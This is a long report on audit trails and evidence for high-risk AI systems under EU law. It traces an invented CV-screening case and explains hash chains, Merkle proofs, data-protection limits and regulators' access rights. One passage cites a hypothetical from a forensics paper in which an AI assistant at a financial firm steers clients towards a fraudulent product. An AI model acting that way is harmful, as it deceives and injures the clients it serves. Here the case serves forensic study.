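These methods are some way from routine use. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still leaves linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions to future research. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models have begun to adopt safety cases too,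 but Feakins and colleagues criticise the research behind them for focusing on the decision to deploy and neglecting evidence from the rest of the system's life.

### The CV case, entry by entry

The following trail and all its figures are invented. It assumes that the provider and the employer kept their logs and agreed on common identifiers.

| Entry | Month | Written by | Content | Refers to |
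|---|---|---|---|---|
| REQ-12 | 0 | Product manager | The selection-rate ratio must be at least 0.80 | HAZ-4, unfair exclusion after a career break |
| TEST-31 | 0 | Test software | Ratio of 0.86 | REQ-12, version 1 |
| TEST-44 | 9 | Test software | Better matching accuracy; no ratio test | Version 2 |
| WAIVER-2 | 9 | Head of product | Release may proceed without a ratio test if live monitoring checks the ratio within a month. Reason: customer deadline | REQ-12, version 2 |
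| APPROVAL-15 | 9 | Head of product | Approves the release | Version 2, TEST-44, WAIVER-2 |
| DEPLOY-15 | 9 | Release software | Version 2 goes live at the employer | Version 2, APPROVAL-15 |
| RANK-5521 | 9 | CV-screening system | Application A-5521 ranks 212th | Version 2 |
| ALARM-7 | 10 | Monitoring software | 300 of 1,000 applicants without a career break pass, and 210 of 1,000 with one. Ratio of 0.70 | REQ-12, version 2 |
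| INCIDENT-3 | 14 | Employer's complaints staff | Applicant alleges unfair treatment of a career break | Application A-5521 |

The complaint contains an application number but no version. The ranking log contains both, so it connects the complaint to everything else. In SQL, the standard language for searching databases, the query could be:

```
SELECT   e.time, e.entry, e.written_by, e.content
FROM     trail AS complaint
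JOIN     trail AS ranking
         ON  ranking.application = complaint.application
         AND ranking.type = 'ranking'
JOIN     trail AS e
         ON  e.version = ranking.version
WHERE    complaint.entry = 'INCIDENT-3'
  AND    e.type <> 'ranking'
ORDER BY e.time;
```

The query starts from the complaint, finds the ranking for the same application, gets the version from it, and lists every other event for that version. It returns TEST-44, WAIVER-2, APPROVAL-15, DEPLOY-15 and ALARM-7. The waiver and the alarm both refer to REQ-12, and a search for that number returns the original requirement and the test result of 0.86. If other employers were using version 2, their alarms would also appear, which could reveal a pattern that no single complaint would show.

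The investigator now knows that version 2 ranked the applicant and that the head of product approved it based on an accuracy test. The manager knew that nobody had repeated the ratio test, because this is recorded in the waiver. The waiver required live monitoring to check the ratio within a month. The monitoring software did so and found a breach, but the trail has no record of anyone acknowledging the alarm, and the complaint came four months later.

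The missing acknowledgement is informative only if the organisation requires staff to log acknowledgements. Even then, it doesn't show that somebody was careless. Nirujan and colleagues report that poorly calibrated monitors can produce so many unhelpful alarms that staff lose trust in them, and sometimes ignore them or switch them off. If the same mailbox received 400 alarms in month 10, the alarm system is more at fault than whoever read the mailbox. An investigator should therefore retrieve the other alarms too.

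The provider might also argue that the breach was due to chance. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.82, so the underlying ratio could be slightly above the threshold, though it is very unlikely that the two groups had equal selection rates. This uncertainty would have been a good reason to check the next batch in month 11, but it did not justify doing nothing.

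The provider then adds an entry that reopens the design file:

- **Entry:** REVIEW-1, month 14, owned by the head of compliance.
- **Reopens:** REQ-12 and the assumption that rewarding unbroken employment is fair.
- **Because of:** ALARM-7 and INCIDENT-3.
- **Immediate steps:** preserve version 2, its settings and the relevant CVs before changing anything, then check the ratio for every employer that uses it.
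- **New requirement, REQ-13:** repeat the ratio test before each release, with no waivers. A named person must answer each alarm within five working days.

REQ-13 replaces REQ-12 from that date, but REQ-12 stays in the trail so a later reader can see which rule applied when the applicant was rejected. The owner is someone other than the head of product, because the head of product approved version 2 and would be reviewing their own decision.

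### Sequence is not cause

The main objection is that an audit trail records the order of events, not their causes. In the bank scenario that Ojewale and colleagues describe, investigators still have to analyse the logs and interview staff. In the CV case, the ratio fell after the update, but something else may have caused the fall. The employer may have advertised different jobs in month 10 and attracted different applicants, or the developer of the language model may have changed it that month.

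The group figures are also weak evidence about any one applicant. If the ratio had stayed at 0.86, 258 of the 1,000 applicants with career breaks would have passed instead of 210. So even if the update caused the whole fall, as few as 48 of the 790 rejected applicants, or about 6 per cent, may have been rejected because of it. The applicant who complained could easily be among the other 94 per cent.

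Running the old version on the same inputs would give better evidence. The results below are invented and assume a shortlist of 50 for this vacancy.

| Re-run | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 on the same 2,000 CVs | Ratio of 0.85 | The update lowered the ratio. A result near 0.70 would point to a change in the applicants instead |
| Version 1 on every CV for this vacancy | The applicant ranks 38th | Version 1 would have shortlisted this applicant |
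| Version 2 on every CV for this vacancy, after closing the gap in this one | The applicant ranks 41st | Version 2's treatment of the career break kept the applicant off the shortlist |

To test whether the gap in the applicant's CV affected the result, the investigator should re-run the system with the dates of the earlier jobs shifted to close the gap. Adding years of work instead would also change the applicant's experience, so the re-run would not isolate the effect of the gap.

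*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what a faithful re-run may depend on: the model version, how the system prepared the input, its settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), any documents it retrieved, the state of its tools, and which of several models handled the request. If some of these are missing, the same CV may receive a different score for reasons unrelated to the update. If randomness is the only problem, the investigator can run each version many times and compare the spread of ranks. The conclusion is then a probability, for example that version 1 shortlists the applicant in 90 runs out of 100.

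A missing model is a worse problem. The supplier may update it without notice or retire it before the investigation starts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. They note that the EU AI Act defines no such mechanism. Attestation would prove which model the CV system had used, but it would not make a retired model available again.

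If the CV provider logged the language model's replies in full, it may be able to partly remedy this by running them through version 1's scoring code to see how the ranking changes. This works only if version 1 would have sent the language model the same request. If the month-9 update changed the request's wording, the log contains no reply to the old wording, and the provider cannot reconstruct one.

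If a re-run is impossible, the investigator has to compare cases. If some employers stayed on version 1 during month 10, their ratios show what happened without the update, provided that their vacancies and applicants were similar. A trail that records each employer's version makes this comparison easy to set up. Nirujan and colleagues describe another method, in which engineers map how the environment, the AI system and its components influence one another. When a measurement shifts, software uses the map to estimate how much each possible source contributed. This can help to separate a fault in reading CVs from a real change in the applicants, but the estimates depend on the map's accuracy.

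The strength of the conclusion also depends on what the investigator can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer, with access to its training data and internal weights, reaches a high-confidence finding about the cause. The firm has logs and settings but not the model's internals, and reaches a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can show that the behaviour was harmful but not what caused it. Nobody has yet tested the framework on a set of real investigations, but it suggests that the CV provider could establish what its own update did and still need the language model's developer to explain a change inside that model.

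Even a perfect re-run covers only the software. The recruiter made the final decision, and might have rejected the applicant even if the software had ranked them 38th. To find out, the investigator would have to look at how the recruiter treated similar people who reached the shortlist, and ask the recruiter why.

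## How can records be protected from tampering without keeping too much personal data?

In the CV case, WAIVER-2 let version 2 go live without a ratio test and recorded a customer deadline as the reason. After the complaint in month 14, somebody at the provider could be tempted to change that reason to "test tool out of service". An investigator can rely on the trail only if such an edit would be visible. Engineers have inexpensive, well-understood methods for making edits visible, but these methods rely on keeping entries permanently, and data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data.

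### How a hash chain reveals an edit

The hashing used to identify model files can also protect the audit trail, because editing a record changes its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from a single word to a whole model, into a hash of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it. The open-source library by Ojewale and colleagues works this way, with the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first entry. Three entries from the CV trail might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

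| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TEST-44: better accuracy, no ratio test | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | WAIVER-2: release may proceed; reason, customer deadline | 7c1e | b208 |
| 3 | APPROVAL-15: head of product approves version 2 | b208 | 41fa |

If someone changes the reason in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes, say, e93d. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b208, so the link between them breaks. The library's checking function recomputes every hash in order and reports the position of the first mismatch.

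This check catches a careless editor, but not a provider that controls the whole chain. The provider can write e93d into entry 3, compute a new hash for that entry, and update every later entry in the same way. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the rewritten chain passes the check. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the shorter chain has no broken links. Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but the checker also needs a separate source showing where the chain should end.

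Digital signatures help if different people hold the signing keys. If the head of product signs WAIVER-2 with a personal key, the provider's administrators cannot alter it without that person's cooperation. In this example, however, the head of product has the strongest motive to alter it.

Older designs for secure logs treated the computer keeping the log as honest until an attacker took it over, and aimed to protect the entries made before then. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats the log's operator as untrusted at all times. This suits an audit trail better, because the company that keeps the trail may itself want to change it.

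### Lodging a hash with an outsider

The usual remedy is *anchoring*, in which the operator regularly sends its latest hash to an outside party. After APPROVAL-15, the provider could send 41fa to a timestamping service, which stores it with the date. In month 14, the investigator recomputes the chain up to entry 3. The original entries produce 41fa but the rewritten ones do not, and the provider cannot change the service's copy. The service receives only the hash, never the entries.

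Anchoring protects only entries that have already been anchored. A provider that lodges a hash once a month can rewrite up to a month of entries. Hourly anchoring is better and adds little overhead, because the hash stays the same size however long the chain is. A lodged hash also shows only that an entry existed by the date of lodging. If a waiver dated month 9 first appears under a hash from month 14, the provider probably backdated it.

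A mismatch shows that somebody changed the record, but recovering the original wording requires a second copy. Write-once storage makes records harder to change, although whoever controls the storage may still be able to destroy it. Rule 17a-4 long required US brokers to use such storage if they kept records electronically.

The provider could also keep two chains from the start, one more flattering than the other, and submit hashes from both to the outside party. The provider could then show each reader whichever chain it preferred. To prevent this, the outside party can publish every hash it receives under the provider's name, or auditors can compare the hashes they have received. Both methods work only if someone compares the hashes. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that is never examined.

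### Checking one entry among a million

A simple hash chain is slow to check. To connect the applicant's ranking to a hash lodged a week later, the investigator needs every entry in between, including other applicants' rankings. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

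The saving comes from a *Merkle tree*. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers all the entries. The tree below has the same shape as an example in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, and holds the last seven entries of the CV trail.

```
                   root
               /          \
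             k              l
           /   \          /   \
         g       h      i       j
        / \     / \    / \      |
       a   b   c   d  e   f     |
       |   |   |   |  |   |     |
       1   2   3   4  5   6     7

1 TEST-44      2 WAIVER-2    3 APPROVAL-15   4 DEPLOY-15
5 RANK-5521    6 ALARM-7     7 INCIDENT-3
```

Suppose the provider has lodged the root with an outsider, and the investigator wants to check that RANK-5521 is in the log. The provider supplies the entry and three hashes: f, j and k. This is an *inclusion proof*, and the investigator checks it in four steps:

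1. Hash the entry to get e.
2. Hash e and f together to get i.
3. Hash i and j together to get l.
4. Hash k and l together, and compare the result with the lodged root.

If the hashes match, the investigator knows the entry was in the log in exactly that form, without having to read the other six entries. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

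A *consistency proof* shows that a log has gained entries without any earlier ones being changed or removed. When the log had four entries, its root was k. If the provider lodged k in month 9, it can later supply l, and an auditor can hash k and l together to get the root of the seven-entry log. If somebody had altered WAIVER-2 after k was lodged, the result would not match the new root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

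Certificate Transparency uses these proofs to protect the web. A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes give one to the wrong party. Public logs let the owners of a web address look for certificates they never requested, though the logs do not prevent those certificates from being issued. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log cannot later prove that it included the certificate, the timestamp is evidence that the log was not run properly. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could still show different versions of a log to different people, which is the two-chain problem again, so users have to trust each log's operator to some extent.

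The IETF, the internet standards body, has since extended the idea beyond certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that records statements companies sign about their products, such as test results or release approvals. The service checks that each statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can verify offline. The statements may be encrypted.

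In the CV case, the language model's developer, the provider and the employer could each register statements under one agreed identifier for the system. An investigator could then put the statements in order without any of them having to trust another's log. The architecture covers software supply chains, so it suits recording releases and approvals better than recording thousands of rankings a day. It makes false statements harder to hide later, though Birkholz and colleagues do not expect it to stop dishonest companies from making them.

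### What an intact log cannot prove

These checks cover only the entries that somebody wrote, so the proofs can succeed even if a ranking never reached the log, an entry was false from the start, or somebody turned logging off for a week. Crosby and Wallach assume that the software submitting events follows the procedure, and accept that a malicious submitter could insert garbage. Once an attacker fully controls the computer that creates the log, no cryptographic method protects the entries it writes afterwards.

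An anchored chain can show that the provider had recorded "customer deadline" as the reason in WAIVER-2 by a certain date in month 9, but not that the reason was true. The chain would still verify if the real reason was that an engineer had run the ratio test, disliked the result and left it out. Even so, an entry from month 9 is better evidence than an explanation written after the complaint.

Missing records are easier to notice if the employer's intake system numbers each application before the CV system receives it. A log with rankings for applications 5520 and 5522 but not 5521 is then visibly incomplete. The numbers can't come from logging software that assigns them only as it writes, because an event it drops would never get a number and would leave no gap in the sequence.

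A *heartbeat* is an entry that the software writes at regular intervals, such as once a minute, even when nothing else happens. A three-hour gap in heartbeats shows that logging stopped, but not why. Somebody could switch off the ranking entries and leave the heartbeats running, so each heartbeat should include the number of applications processed since the last one and a hash of the current logging settings.

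Separate custody means entries go straight to a store run by another department or company, so the engineers who built version 2 cannot delete them. The engineers can still stop sending entries, which is why separate custody works best with heartbeats.

The most convincing check is to compare the log with records that other people keep for their own purposes. Suppose the employer's recruitment database shows 2,000 applications in month 9 and the language model's developer billed the provider for 2,000 calls, one for each CV, but the log has only 1,940 rankings. The investigator can ask what happened to the other 60. To conceal them, the provider would also have to change the employer's database and the developer's invoice. This check cannot reveal missing records of events that left no trace elsewhere, such as a ratio test that an engineer ran on a laptop and deleted.

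A stricter approach would follow Certificate Transparency, under which browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, making unlogged certificates useless. The release software in the CV case could likewise refuse to start version 2 without a receipt for APPROVAL-15, and the recruiter's screen could show a rank only after the log had confirmed the entry. However, a fault in the log would then halt recruitment. An employer could tolerate that for an afternoon, but a hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients would need to let the system run and store the entries locally until the log recovered.

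### Permanent records and the duty to delete

Preventing anyone from removing a log entry unnoticed also makes it hard to erase personal data from that entry. Logs of hiring decisions may contain CVs, scores and recruiters' names, and medical logs contain health data, which have extra legal protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to delete or anonymise the data once they have achieved that purpose. People can also ask an organisation to correct or erase their data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed for legal claims, so an employer does not have to destroy an applicant's ranking while a complaint about it is open.

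The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen argues that the AI Act's six-month minimum gives organisations a clear justification for keeping logs that long. To keep them longer, the employer needs its own reason, such as the time that applicants have to bring a claim. The fact that deleting records would break the chain is not a good reason to keep them forever. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected that argument in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). An organisation cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR on the grounds that its technology makes deletion impossible, and a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically an appropriate retention period.

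A blockchain is a chain of hashed blocks, and many participants hold copies of it. Most audit trails are simpler because one company runs them. Parts of the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) blockchain guidelines do not apply to a chain that a single entity controls, but the EDPB still expects that entity to assess whether it needs the chain, and suggests that the protective measures in the guidelines could be useful.

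The usual compromise is to keep the proof permanently and the content temporarily. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar for busy systems, with hashes and redacted summaries in the trail that point to fuller logs under stricter access controls. For CV screening, the division might look like this:

| Store | Contents | When the employer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent trail | Random entry number, date, event type, software version, hash of the content | Not routinely |
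| Content store | CV, score, rank, recruiter's decision | When the time for claims has passed |
| Lookup table | Which application belongs to which entry number, and the secret used to compute the hash | Together with the content |

The permanent trail stays unchanged when the employer deletes the other two, so its hashes still verify. The remaining records show that version 2 ranked somebody on a certain day, but INCIDENT-3 would no longer lead to RANK-5521, because the application number that linked them is gone. The records of the test, waiver, approval and alarm can stay because they contain no applicant's data. An investigator who arrives after the deletion could therefore still find out what the provider knew about version 2, but not how version 2 had ranked this person.

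Some companies instead encrypt the content and destroy the key when the data should be erased. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Each applicant needs a separate key, or erasing one person's data would erase everyone's. According to the EDPB, encrypted personal data remain personal data. Destroying the key protects people only if the key has not already leaked, and only until someone breaks the encryption, which becomes more likely the longer the organisation keeps the encrypted copy.

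A provider could also use data protection as an excuse to delete a ranking that reflects badly on it. The trail should therefore record the date of each deletion, the rule that required it and the person or program that carried it out. A complaint should suspend deletion of the records concerned. As a stronger safeguard, Crosby and Wallach label the entries in the Merkle tree with attributes, which lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. In the CV case, the rule could be to delete rankings that are more than three years old and have no open complaint.

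### Are hashes personal data?

A plain hash of personal data is often easy to reverse by guessing, even though it looks anonymous. Suppose the permanent trail contains a hash of each applicant's name and date of birth. Someone who knows an applicant's name can hash it with each of the roughly 29,000 dates in the past 80 years and look for a match, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Adding a long random secret to the input before hashing stops anyone without the secret from testing guesses about the original data. The EDPB still treats the resulting hash as personal data. Once the organisation has deleted the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the secret never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB also describes *cryptographic commitments*, which can offer a stronger guarantee. With the right kind, once the organisation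 has deleted the original data and the value needed to check them, nobody can recover or even recognise the data from the remaining commitment.

The EDPB guidelines are somewhat unclear about whether hashed personal data can go on a blockchain. The EDPB accepts a hash made with a secret key as suitable proof that data existed, if an organisation really needs to put personal data there. Elsewhere it advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in plain, encrypted or hashed form, because the data is so hard to erase or correct. The safest reading is that a hash of personal data should go into the permanent trail only if the organisation needs the proof and has a working way to delete the secret key.

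Other fields can also identify people. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB lists transaction identifiers and event logs among the data that may be personal if they make someone identifiable. The table above therefore gives a date instead of an exact time. If the employer still has a rejection email sent at 10:04, an entry from 10:04 could identify the applicant even after the lookup table is gone.

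Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who holds it. The law firm Sidley reports in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the EDPB's July draft follows the EU Court of Justice: the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. On that approach, a daily Merkle root would probably be anonymous to a timestamping service that has no CVs, secrets or lookup table. The individual hashes would remain personal data for the employer until it deleted the means of linking them to applicants.

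The Commission proposed writing such a test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. A spring 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union left the definition unchanged, and the reform was still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). An employer designing a trail now should assume that its own hashes are personal data.

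### Logs as a way to watch staff

The log also contains data about the recruiter. To check that a person reviewed the rankings, the employer has to record who opened which CV, and when. The blog datenschutz notizen describes a bank whose logs can show whether staff assess the AI's credit recommendations or approve them without checking. A manager could use the same entries to rank those staff by speed.

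To limit such misuse, Ojewale and colleagues call for access to logs to be legitimate, proportionate and open to audit. The GDPR also helps to some extent by barring organisations from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. An employer that collected review times to check human oversight would struggle to justify using them to set bonuses.

Using the log to time recruiters would also make it less reliable. A recruiter who knows the employer counts seconds can leave each CV open while doing something else, and the log will then make it look as if the recruiter reviewed each one carefully.

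The employer can reduce the risk by logging a code for each recruiter and giving the list that matches codes to names to someone outside the recruiter's line of management, such as the data protection officer. That person would release a name only in response to a particular complaint, and the trail would record the release. Routine monitoring could use totals for the whole team. But in a team of two, everyone will know whose code is whose, so the employer would have to restrict who can read the entries.

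## Who holds the records, who can demand them, and what follows if they are missing?

An intact log doesn't help an investigator who has no right to see it. In the CV case, three companies each hold part of the audit trail, while the rejected applicant has only the rejection email.

| Record | Usual holder | Duty to keep it under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the language model was trained and tested | The model's developer | Separate documentation rules for general-purpose models |
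| Calls to the language model | The model's developer, and the provider if it saves them | Only if the provider or employer controls them as part of the system's logs |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years |
| Log of the rankings | Whoever runs the system's servers | At least six months |
| Recruiters' reasons, and the complaint | Employer | None expressly |

The employer learns of the harm first, because the applicant complains to it. The employer must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, but it first has to recognise the complaint as a possible incident. The provider holds the changelog and test results that would help the employer do so.

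### Logs "under their control"

Providers have to keep a system's logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The same condition applies to deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and to authorities' right to see a provider's logs under Article 21, but the Act does not define control.

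If the provider runs the CV system on its own servers and recruiters use it through a browser, the provider probably controls the logs. If the employer installs the software on its own machines, the employer controls them, and the provider may never see an entry. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, the provider may store the logs with a cloud company and let the employer download them for 30 days. The provider and the employer could then each believe the other is responsible for keeping them.

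The language model's developer has its own record of each call, but Articles 19 and 26 apply only to the provider and deployer of the high-risk system. If neither of them controls that record, the developer can delete it the next day without breaching either article, leaving only the replies the provider logged itself.

The condition is reasonable, since a company can't keep logs it doesn't have. But it also gives companies a reason not to take control of them. An employer that turns down the option to export its logs has fewer records to store, secure and hand over later.

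### What suppliers have to hand over

Article 25 is the Act's main rule on passing information between companies, and the European Union strengthened it in July 2026. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms.

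The CV provider therefore needs an agreement with the developer of its language model, but whether it helps an investigator depends on its terms. The developer could argue that the provider needs only test results and a list of known weaknesses for compliance. To trace the month-9 rejection, the provider would also want notice of every change to the model, a fixed period for keeping call records, and a promise to preserve them after a complaint. The signed references between the two companies' records that Ojewale and colleagues propose would need a clause too. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could include such clauses.

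The employer may have the logs, but Article 25 doesn't require a similar agreement between the provider and the employer. They have to negotiate one themselves. The duty to agree terms with suppliers starts in December 2027 for systems like this one, so a provider signing a three-year supply contract now should include those terms.

An employer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate and, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

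This duty has a potentially important exception. For example, the employer might turn a general text-summarising tool into a CV screener. If the tool's maker has clearly specified that customers must not convert it into a high-risk system, this rule does not require the maker to hand over anything. The employer then has a provider's duties but lacks the records a provider would normally hold. In principle, the employer still needs a written agreement with the maker as a supplier, but a maker that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign one.

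### Often, no outsider reads the file before release

The provider of a CV-screening system carries out its own conformity assessment, as do providers of systems for most other Annex III uses, including education and credit. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, currently deal with only one Annex III category, biometric systems, according to the recitals to the July amendment.

This also affects what the ten-year archive contains. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the list, which includes changes approved by a notified body and the body's decisions, "where applicable". The CV system has neither, so its archive contains no outside assessment of the month-9 update. The provider must keep the file available to national authorities but does not have to send it to them.

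The first outsider to read the file may therefore be an official investigating a harm years later. An outside assessor who had asked in month 0 how the version in the test report matched the one in the log could have found a missing link while it was still easy to fix. Outside assessment would not guarantee this, because an assessor can approve a tidy file without tracing any record from one document to another.

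### What can the authorities demand?

A national market surveillance authority has the broadest access. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, it is entitled to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely where appropriate. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. For the CV complaint, this restriction should rarely matter, because re-running the two versions would reveal more than reading their code.

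If the missing information concerns the language model, the national authority may be unable to get it from a developer in another country. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, an authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get the information can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, but the developer may have deleted its call records by then.

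The AI Office supervises many of the AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the new Article 75a, its officials can inspect these companies' premises, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during an inspection. The Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The article does not require a formal investigation before a retention order, and a company that ignores such an order can be fined.

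The Act does not give national authorities, which would handle the CV case, an equally explicit power to order retention. When the applicant complains in month 14, the national authority can immediately demand a copy of the log, which protects the evidence if the authority knows what to ask for. But it often won't yet know which company controls the log, or whether other applicants' rankings matter. With only a month left before the minimum retention period ends, a general order to stop deleting records would be more useful.

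Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, must request documentation through the market surveillance authority. The authority must grant access without undue delay and get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The original version, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, let these bodies request documentation directly and inform the authority. An equality body investigating the applicant's case therefore now depends on the authority's speed and priorities.

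The change has some advantages for equality bodies. They can now request "information or documentation" instead of documentation alone, which makes it easier to argue that logs are included. The amended right is also no longer limited to Annex III systems. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents don't settle whether discrimination occurred, equality bodies can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

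### What can the applicant demand?

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page. The complaint gives the authority a reason to look at the records, but doesn't give the person who complained a copy of them.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers most Annex III systems and applies if a decision based on a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention version numbers, test results or logs.

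*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant who learns only that "the system ranked your CV and a recruiter reviewed the shortlist" could not do that. The explanation becomes useful if the employer adds that the system reduced the score because of a career break, which the employer can do only if somebody recorded that reason or can reproduce it.

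Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

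An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to them.

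For the CV applicant, such an explanation might be: "With no gap between your jobs, you would have ranked 41st instead of 212th." Working this out would require re-running the month-9 version with the gap closed. The words "actually applied" also mean that describing a later version would not be enough. The ruling doesn't require companies to maintain an audit trail, but a company without one may be unable to give an accurate answer.

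A company can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it says is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

Whether the GDPR right covers the CV case depends on how much the employer relies on the ranking. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If recruiters never look below 50th place, a rank of 212th is in effect a rejection, and the applicant has a good argument that the GDPR right applies. If recruiters read every CV and used the ranking as one factor among several, Article 86 is the more likely basis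 for a request.

### A claim with the records, and without them

The EU's revised rules on defective products give a company a stronger reason to produce its records. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable, even without fault, for damage their defective products cause. It counts software as a product. National laws based on it apply to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

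The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a lost job opportunity or discrimination as such, so the CV applicant probably has no claim under it.

Suppose that in September 2028, after the AI Act's duties for medical devices have begun, a manufacturer releases software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. In February 2030 it ships version 3. In March, staff at a hospital that uses the software receive no alert about one patient's scan, treatment starts four hours late, and the patient is left partly paralysed. The patient sues the manufacturer in May 2031.

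The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A neurologist's opinion that the stroke was visible on the scan, together with hospital notes showing no alert, would probably be enough. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present technical material in a form the patient's lawyers can understand.

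Suppose the manufacturer produces the log and the test report. The log shows that version 3 scored the scan at 0.31, below the alert threshold of 0.50. The test report shows that version 3 missed 9 strokes in 100 on this type of scanner, compared with 4 in 100 for version 2. The patient can use both to prove a defect. If the patient proves it and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. Injury from delayed treatment is arguably typical of this defect. The manufacturer could still try to prove that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

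The same log could instead clear the manufacturer. If it shows that the software sent an alert at 02:15 and a hospital computer failed to display it, most of the patient's case for a defect fails. Without the log, the manufacturer would have only its own account to set against the hospital's notes.

If the log is missing, the result depends on why:

| What happened to the log | Likely consequence for the manufacturer |
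|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but doesn't disclose it | The court must presume a defect |
| The software had no logging function, although the law required one | The court must presume a defect once the patient shows this |
| The manufacturer deleted it after seven months, under its normal schedule | Unclear; probably no automatic presumption |
| Only the hospital had it | No presumption for failing to disclose it |

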